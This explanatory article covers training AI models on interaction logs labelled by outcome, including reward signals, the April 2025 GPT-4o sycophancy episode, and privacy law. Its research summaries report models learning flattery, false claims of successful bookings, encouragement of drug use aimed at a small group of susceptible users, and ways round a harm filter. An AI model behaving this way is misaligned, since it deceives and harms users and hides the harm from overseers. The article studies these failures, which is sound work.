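# Training AI on records of real human interactions labelled by outcome

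## What an interaction log contains and how it becomes a training signal

An interaction log is a stored record of real exchanges between people, or between people and an AI system. Support desks keep chat transcripts, sales teams keep call recordings, some therapy services keep records of sessions, and AI companies keep users' conversations with their assistants. Logs often also include some indication of the result, such as a sale, a star rating or a patient's symptom score a month later. This is called an outcome label, and it gives developers a basis, which the text alone lacks, for treating some exchanges as examples to follow and others as mistakes to avoid.

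A hypothetical support desk has 10,000 stored chats. Each has a transcript and a box that the employee who handled it could tick to mark it "resolved". Some customers left a rating afterwards, and a very few complained. Real desks keep similar records. The software firm that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied in *Generative AI at Work* (2023) tracked how long chats took, what share of them its employees resolved, and how randomly chosen customers answered a survey.

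### Feedback and proxies

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, through ratings and complaints. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what the user does next, such as copying an answer, rephrasing the request or leaving. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but much harder to get, because it takes effort from the user and asking for it can disrupt the conversation, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

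*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns, or 0.6%. By comparison, about 83% of the users' turns followed an AI response and so could contain a reaction to it. Many of these messages contain no reaction because the user has moved on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% retried an earlier request with a clarification or correction, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

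The implicit feedback in chat logs is mostly correction, whereas research on recommendation systems has usually treated implicit feedback as positive. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how people who know that a feed responds to their behaviour now adjust that behaviour deliberately to steer the feed, so this feedback is no longer really implicit.

All of these marks are proxies, measurable substitutes that may not match what one cares about. The support desk cares whether the customer's problem went away, but it has only a tick, a few stars or silence. For each prompt and response, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the user's true preference, Y\*, which nobody observes, from an observed signal, Y, such as a copy, a like or a share. A third variable, T, is 1 if the user gives feedback and 0 if not. A copy depends on both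 Y\* and T, so a missing copy may mean that the user disliked the answer, or that they liked it but had no reason to copy it. Similarly, a customer who reads the reply, fixes the printer and closes the window leaves the same record as one who gives up.

### Why developers want real exchanges

Developers usually teach a language model which answers people prefer by paying annotators to compare them. Jin and colleagues observe that the amount of data then grows only with the labelling budget. The annotators also judge isolated prompts from outside the situation in which somebody needed the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that annotators follow predefined guidelines, and that their judgements may not match what everyday users want. Real use produces feedback without paid annotators. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems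 should never stop learning, gives the examples of ride-sharing platforms, which track completed rides, and coding assistants, which measure how often programmers accept a suggestion.

Simulation is another way to get training data cheaply. A developer can build a good simulation of a computer for a coding model to practise on, but the person who oversees the work is much harder to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this reason in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* for training a coding model at the software company Cursor on interactions with its real users.

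Outcome labels can also capture information that isn't in the transcript. A rater reading a support transcript can judge whether the reply was clear and polite, but not whether the customer came back the next morning with the same fault. The support desk can record that in a label it adds a week later.

### Learning from people and learning from an earlier model

A policy is a rule for choosing what to say or do in each situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition, a probability distribution over actions given the current state, written π(a|s). In a support chat, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The policy that a developer trains is usually a language model.

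In a human-to-human log, people made the decisions. A learner that copies them well will end up about as good as they were, but with outcome labels it can sometimes do better. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) uses 11,627 sales calls from a European telecommunications firm to train a model that follows the transcript and decides whether to end the call, but never speaks to the customer. The salespeople were poor examples to copy because their failed calls lasted almost three minutes on average. The paper instead derives the best decision from each call's outcome, which was to quit at the first opportunity if the call ended without a sale and to stay on the line if it ended with one. It then fine-tunes GPT-4.1 (trains the existing model further) to make that decision from the transcript so far. On calls the model had not seen in training, a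 version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36%.

This worked partly because waiting does not alter a sales call, so a recording of the complete call shows what would have followed from either choice. Most logs don't show this. A different reply in a support chat would have changed the rest of the conversation, and the log doesn't show how.

In a human-to-AI log, an earlier model wrote the replies, and the aim is to improve on that model. Simply training on its replies can reinforce its faults.

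### The self-feeding chatbot

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk chatbot that drew new training examples from its own conversations. They first trained it on up to 131,000 examples from PersonaChat, a collection of chats in which pairs of crowdworkers tried to get to know each other. They also trained a separate classifier, on 1,000 rated examples, to estimate how satisfied the other person was. The classifier relied on that person's latest message, because a reply such as "What are you talking about?" reveals a mistake much more clearly than the bot's own words do. It detected mistakes far better than methods based on the bot's uncertainty about what to say next. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the best uncertainty method. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of mistakes a method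 finds with the share of its alarms that are right.

Once the bot was talking to people, if the estimated satisfaction at a given turn was above 0.5, the system stored the person's next message as an example of what to say in that context. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. The answer became a different kind of example, which trained the model to predict the correction a person would give. The researchers then retrained the bot on the old and new examples together.

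They tested the bot by having it pick from 20 candidates the reply a person had actually given. When it started with 20,000 human-to-human examples, adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 corrections raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with all 131,000, the same addition raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 stored messages, and Hancock and colleagues point out that each correction answered a mistake the bot had made.

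Adding about 33,000 of the bot's own replies to the 20,000 human examples it was trained to copy lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. Adding only the replies with good satisfaction scores still lowered it to 22.7%.

The "users" in this experiment were crowdworkers recruited to chat. Small talk is unusual in that either party could have spoken either line, whereas a customer's messages don't show a support agent how to reply. A support desk could ask customers for corrections in the same way, but it is unclear whether training on imitation of their messages would help. Production systems now learn from their own conversations too. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, runs on models that learned from de-identified records of its past interactions, and VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had based the models' reinforcement learning on whether customers' issues were actually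 resolved.

### Three routes from log to model

The simplest method is to imitate only the exchanges that ended well. The invented desk would leave out every chat without a "resolved" tick and train a model to predict the support agent's next message from the conversation so far. This requires only ordinary training on text. But the model learns to copy all of the agent's messages in a resolved chat, including the clumsy ones, and it learns nothing from the failed chats.

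The desk could instead keep the failures and use both resolved and unresolved chats to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. It would then adjust the policy so that its replies earn higher scores. Han and colleagues did this with Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can react to a message with a heart, or "Love". Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the reward model enough of them to learn from. They trained it to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart, then used this estimate, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a chat model. In a live trial with randomly assigned users, a version with a modest weight on hearts drew 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight drew 28% more.

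A reward model can score replies that were never sent to a user, so one log can support a great deal of training. Its scores are still only predictions of a proxy, such as heart reactions from users. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, the chat model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The remaining route does without a reward model and reinforces the deployed model directly on users' reactions. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

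0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay quiet whenever it puts the chance of acceptance lower than that. Nobody has to label anything or build a separate predictor of acceptance. The Tab model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

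### On-policy and off-policy data

Direct reinforcement of this kind depends on fresh, on-policy data, which come from the model now in training. Off-policy data come from people or another model. Suppose a programmer rejects a suggestion from Monday's version of Tab. The rejection shows the developers how to adjust that version. The adjustment produces Tuesday's version, which might have suggested something else or nothing at all, so Monday's reactions no longer describe what the model does. Cursor addresses this by collecting new data quickly. At the time of the Tab report, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next round of training.

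Hancock and colleagues saw a similar but small effect. A chatbot that they retrained halfway through collecting its 40,000 corrections ended up 0.4 percentage points more accurate than one that collected them all without retraining partway, because the later corrections addressed mistakes the retrained bot was still making.

All 10,000 chats are off-policy for any model the hypothetical support desk might train, because human agents wrote the replies. Levine and colleagues use the term offline reinforcement learning for learning from a fixed record like this one, without collecting new data. It suits a desk that does not want to experiment on its customers. However, the record contains no evidence about actions the agents never took. If the model learns to offer a refund in its first message, and no agent ever did that, none of the 10,000 chats shows how customers would respond.

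### Questions for the support desk

Before the desk trains anything on its invented log, it has to settle the following:

- Which outcome should count as success: the tick, the rating or something the desk measures later?
- May the desk use its customers' conversations for this purpose at all?
- Which customers and chats are missing from the log, and which are there without a label?
- When a support agent ticks "resolved", how often is it true?
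- Did the agent's behaviour bring about the good ending, or was the problem easy to begin with?
- How many of the chats without a complaint contain bad behaviour that nobody caught?
- How should the desk train on the log, and how will it find out whether the new model is any better?

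## Choosing which outcome to count as success

A single support chat can be marked "resolved", receive a two-star rating and leave the customer with a printer that works for the next three years. A support team training a model on such chats has to decide which of these outcomes counts as success. The choice matters because training pushes the model towards whatever behaviour earns the label, including behaviour nobody wanted. Most outcomes that a log can record fall into one of four groups.

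| Outcome | Example at a support desk | When it becomes visible | Who can judge it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate approval | A star rating or a thumbs-up | Seconds or minutes after the reply | The user, going by what the reply told them | People also reward flattery, reassurance and confident mistakes |
| Continued use | The customer uses the chat service again | Days or weeks later | The company, from its usage records | People return from habit or attachment, or because the problem is still there |
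| Task completion | The refund arrives | When the task ends | A system that records the task, or a user who can see the result | Somebody may only have declared the task finished, or it may have been the wrong task |
| Later benefit | The printer still works a month later | Weeks or months later | The user looking back, or an independent measurement | Other events affect it too, and many people never report back |

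Task completion is close to what the user came for, if the record of it comes from a reliable source. A payment system records whether a refund went out, and a code repository shows whether an edit is still there a week later. When the employee who handled a chat marks it complete, that shows only that they considered the matter closed. A task can also be completed with a bad result, as when a customer buys a printer that doesn't work with their computer. Measuring whether the user benefited later covers that case, and some fields already do this, as therapy services do with symptom scores.

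Continued use is harder to interpret. A customer who returns to a support desk may trust the service or may still have a broken printer, and return visits to a consumer chatbot are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts completion ahead of time spent, and says the company cares "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to useful things.

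People may also come back to things that do them no good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user. They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people never found the friendlier versions more helpful. The friendlier versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social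 health. A company that measured success by whether people wanted to return would still have picked the friendlier versions.

In research with MIT, OpenAI also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to fare worse. This correlation may arise because unhappy people use the chatbot more.

### The case for approval data

Ratings arrive at once, cost nothing and usually apply to a single reply, so the developer knows what the user was reacting to. Negative ratings are especially informative. OpenAI maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even in its account of an update that turned out badly partly because of ratings. This is plausible, because a user who bothers to complain has normally noticed a fault. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, since users can give one to a pleasing falsehood as easily as to a correct answer.

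Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, chose that signal by asking whether it was plentiful enough, whether its meaning was clear and whether it correlated with long-term satisfaction. To test the correlation, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When a user's first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. A similar rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If half of all users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. The association is small, especially since ten points is a very large increase for such a rare reaction, but all three signals were related to staying in the expected direction.

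The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts also predicted them well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. A developer with such a model can predict before release whether users will like a new version.

The reply users like may not be the better one. The same reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users rarely leave a heart after being refused. Training on its scores reduced helpfulness, as judged by a separate reward model, by 4% in the version with a modest weight on hearts and by 16% in the version with three times that weight. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because the chatbot had learned to end conversations, which is when users tend to leave hearts.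 The link between hearts and users staying was found in a chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, so it may not hold after that training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of approval as a training signal happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

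OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects how the models behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anybody rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is

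w × primary + (1 − w) × thumbs,

where w is the weight on the primary signal. At w = 0.8 the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.6 the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The primary signal favours candour just as strongly as before, but it now counts for less.

OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy solely to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI initially thought that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report a simpler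 explanation, which is that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The two accounts agree on the direction of the error, but only OpenAI's includes the other changes as possible causes.

Before release, the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everybody else, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had used largely the same kinds of feedback, so a model trained to please users could be expected to pass. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries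 that users were also more likely to return daily to this version. That measure did not reveal the sycophancy either.

OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. That is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report, in which three employees describe a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created to discuss sycophancy. In either case, the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against positive metrics. It relied on the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision.

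By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began rolling the model back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This only partly fixed the problem, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the restored version, from late March, too sycophantic as well.

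In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The longer account promised changes to how it approves a release:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can block a launch on the strength of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.
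- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes explain known limitations, including those of minor updates.

Most of these promises concern testing, but OpenAI also addressed the choice of outcome. It said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not give the method. Continued use remained a goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose aims included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

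### An earlier warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a much more extreme version of this failure half a year earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round they collected conversations with the current model, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them before the next round.

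"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" tested a chatbot in four settings. Users told it, as a therapy chatbot, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the other settings, they asked for advice about a risky choice, discussed political opinions, or asked it to book travel with a tool that always returned an error. The model had been through safety training and at first showed almost no problematic behaviour in most of these settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Users couldn't see the booking error, so they rated the false confirmation well and an honest report of failure badly. A label taken from the booking system would have recorded these bookings as failures.

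In those runs, every simulated user would reward bad behaviour if it suited them. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users would do this and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups from background information about each user. It encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% and gave everybody else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward, because a model that treated all users alike would lose reward with one group or the other. An average rating, or a spot check of random conversations, would reveal very little of the harm.

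The first of the researchers' two main remedies was to mix standard safety training data into every round, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. The tests detected harm poorly in any case. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were susceptible there was no difference.

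The other remedy was a veto. The researchers used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed these conversations because they looked harmless. In the therapy and political settings the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

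These results depend on feedback that the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show what a model can learn if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do so. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. They used models that are small by today's standards, though the behaviour also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model.

### What real users reward

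*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later studied real users instead of simulated ones. It used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated, looking for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe.

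Ratings were lower when people could see the consequences. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted, then returned to the conversation regretting it. Conversations with signs of this kind had thumbs-up rates well below average. The rate stayed above average where the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still held it. So waiting for the outcome helps only if the person judging it can tell that something has gone wrong. A user who is still deceived a month later can't judge the outcome any better, so it has to be measured in a way that doesn't rely on the user's judgment.

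Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings apply to whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. Curated preference data may therefore be safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although the preference model did not reliably discourage disempowering replies either.

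*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After eight turns, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Counting either approval or intended use as success would therefore have favoured the worse adviser. The study measured stated intentions and did not follow up to see whether people apologised.

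People can also approve of an adviser whose advice doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a real donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. Other evidence suggests that people do act on AI advice. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following a chatbot's guidance on health, careers and relationships. A rating of the adviser therefore doesn't show whether a given person acted on the advice.

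### Labelling after the consequences

If people judge better once they know what happened, a developer could ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) developed the main proposal of this kind, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It starts from the idea that someone who rates advice on the spot is predicting how it will turn out. For example, a shopper who gives a sales assistant five stars is predicting that the television will turn out to be the right one, and the sales assistant has just influenced that prediction.

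In simplified notation, the value that a person assigns on the spot is

V(foresight) = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(s | z).

Here s is the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well things will go for the person if s is true. The belief b depends on z, the person's state of mind after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this value by giving better advice or by making b rosier, and the second is often easier. The hindsight version draws s from somewhere else:

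V(hindsight) = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

The chatbot can no longer improve its score by creating a false impression, because that impression doesn't affect which outcome the evaluator sees. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

The main test was a simulated online shop. For each product category, the chatbot could see a table with three items, their prices and eight features. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the table and had to ask. The customer then bought one of the items or nothing. Under ordinary training, a simulated evaluator compared two chatbots' service straight after this decision. Under hindsight training, the evaluator first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.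 Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each of three settings, which were the shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

A separate score measured the real result. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and the score rose.

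Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person rated the service twice, before and after learning whether a purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
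| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, but among people who used the hindsight-trained one, higher ratings went with better real results. For the other chatbot, ratings and results were not significantly related. People judge advice reasonably well when the adviser is honest with them, so the quality of approval data depends partly on the model they are rating.

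The method's weakness is that it simulates the consequences used in training. This hardly matters in the shop, because a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. The human study also had such a table, and it used scripted chatbot answers and requirements assigned by the researchers. Nobody has a table that shows whether a customer should change their broadband supplier or a patient should leave a marriage. In these cases, a simulator that wrongly predicts a good outcome rewards bad advice, even though it gives the chatbot no reason to deceive. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

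A log that records later outcomes avoids the need to simulate consequences, because the consequences in it really happened. But a log covers only the replies somebody gave, while a simulator can cover others.

### The price of waiting

Labelling interactions by their real, later outcomes is slow. Cursor trains on accepted suggestions in two-hour rounds, so it can fit about twelve into a day, while a support desk that waits 30 days for each label could complete only about twelve in a year. By the end of that year, its products and its customers' questions will have changed.

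Labels collected later are better but scarcer. Suppose 1,000 of a help desk's 10,000 customers leave a rating on the day, and 200 answer a survey a month later. Using the survey instead of the ratings would leave the desk with a fifth as many labels.

Tracing a late result back to one reply is even harder. During that month the customer may have called twice, updated the printer's software or asked a neighbour for help, and each of these dilutes the effect of the original chat. Smaller effects take far more data to detect. A common statistical rule of thumb is that a study needs roughly 4/d² cases per group to detect a difference of d between two groups when about half of all cases succeed. If a better way of replying raises immediate approval by ten percentage points, 400 chats per group are enough. If the same change raises the share of printers that work a month later by one point, the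 desk needs 40,000 per group, several times as many as its whole log contains. Han and colleagues ran into a similar limit at a much larger company, and warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

A developer can reduce the drawbacks of a slow outcome by using it to choose and check a fast one. Han and colleagues did this when they compared hearts with retention. The check needs repeating after every round of training, because a model that has learned to collect the fast signal can do so without improving the slow outcome. The desk can also use clusters of thumbs-down ratings to decide which chats to read, without training a model to avoid every complaint.

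For the invented desk, a sensible main label would be whether the same customer reports the same fault again within seven days. The desk can compute this for every chat without asking anyone, the result is available soon enough to use, and an agent can't get a good result just by sounding reassuring. But a customer who gave up and bought another company's printer would still count as a success, so the desk should also survey a random sample of customers a month later and compare their answers with the label.

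## Getting permission to train on people's conversations

The invented support desk has to link each customer's chats to compute its seven-day label, and it has to know whom to survey a month later. It therefore can't start by deleting every name and calling the log anonymous. Outcome labels make a log more personal than the transcripts alone, because somebody has to match each conversation with what happened to the person afterwards.

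Before anyone reads the file, the desk needs to know who is in it, what those people agreed to, and whether they were told that the desk might train a model on their chats. The answers can differ from chat to chat. Suppose the 10,000 chats cover three years, and the desk added a sentence about AI training to its privacy notice at the start of the third year, after 6,500 of the chats and before the other 3,500.

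### Everyone in the transcript

A person talking to a chatbot has normally accepted the company's terms. In a support chat between two people, usually only the customer has accepted any terms, while the agent works under an employment contract that may not mention AI. Many records also describe people who took no part in the conversation, such as a customer's mother whose account needs fixing, or a husband whose drinking a patient discusses in therapy. These people haven't agreed to anything, and the company may have no way to ask their permission.

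Permission is even harder to get for recorded calls. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its being recorded, and callers who hear that a call is recorded for "quality purposes" haven't been told that it will be used to train a model. A software supplier can also count as a listener. Customers of Verizon, Hulu and other firms sued Google over AI software it supplied to the firms' call centres, and in February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case, *Ambriz v. Google*, go ahead. At that stage, it was enough that the customers alleged Google could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

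### Whether to pay the workers

A model trained on a support log learns to imitate the support agents. Their employer usually owns what they write at work and may be able to sell it. *The New Distressed Asset*, by two attorneys at the US law firm Spencer Fane, describes buyers who look for failed AI companies' Slack archives, engineering records and customer service logs to use as training data. The money from such a sale goes towards paying the company's creditors.

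An employer can argue that wages already covered the chats, just as they cover an experienced agent's help with writing a staff manual. One agent's share is also hard to price. If 40 agents wrote 250 chats each, leaving any one of them out would barely change the model. But a person still has to do the work a manual describes, whereas a model can do the work itself, long after the agent has left. The agents also accepted their wages before anyone could copy their skill like this. The case for paying them extra is strongest when the company plans to employ fewer agents or relies mostly on its best ones' chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raise the question of payment for the top performers in their study.

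If the desk does pay agents, a flat payment is better than a bonus for each resolved chat, which would give them a reason to tick the box on chats they hadn't resolved. A hypothetical pool of £20,000 would give each of the 40 agents £500, however their chats ended.

European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so they seldom accept consent as grounds for using staff data. The desk would therefore need grounds other than its agents' consent, and would still have to tell them what it was doing. It should also stop managers from using the labelled log to discipline agents, since that is a separate purpose.

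### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. This rule is called purpose limitation. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company has to consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards are in place. A support desk that trains its own support model on customers' chats is using them for something fairly close to the reason the customers wrote in. Selling the chats to a developer of general-purpose chatbots would be much harder to defend.

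The company also needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest doesn't require anyone's consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in December 2024 how it applies to AI models. The company must be pursuing a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh its own. Those people's reasonable expectations count in this balance, and they have a right to object.

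The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, prohibiting their use unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest. Health data can also appear in logs from outside clinics. For example, a customer might tell a printer company that she missed a delivery because she was having chemotherapy.

A company that removes names from chats before passing them on still has to tell people about it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone.

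The United States has no general federal law of this kind. According to the Spencer Fane attorneys, California requires a company's use of personal data to be consistent with the purposes it disclosed when it collected the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already held.

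HIPAA, a federal health privacy law, binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most wellness apps. Once a provider has de-identified a record, HIPAA no longer protects it and allows the provider to train on it without asking the patient. The provider can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and exact dates, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

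### Opt-in, opt-out, payment and de-identification

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | What it fails to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in: the company uses a chat only if the person says yes | It gives the best evidence that the person agreed, and suits health data | One speaker's yes doesn't cover the other people in the transcript |
| Opt-out: the company uses the chat unless the person objects | It keeps most of the log and gives people who object a way out | Silence may only mean that the person never saw the notice, and a late objection doesn't undo past training |
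| Exchange: the person gets money or a free service for the log | People receive something for their data, and can see that they are making a trade | Those who most need the money or the service are least able to refuse |
| De-identification at source: names come out before the developer receives anything | A leak or a curious employee at the developer does less damage | Free text can still identify people, and nobody has agreed to anything |

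To build WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, its creators offered free access to the chatbot to people who agreed to let them collect the transcripts.

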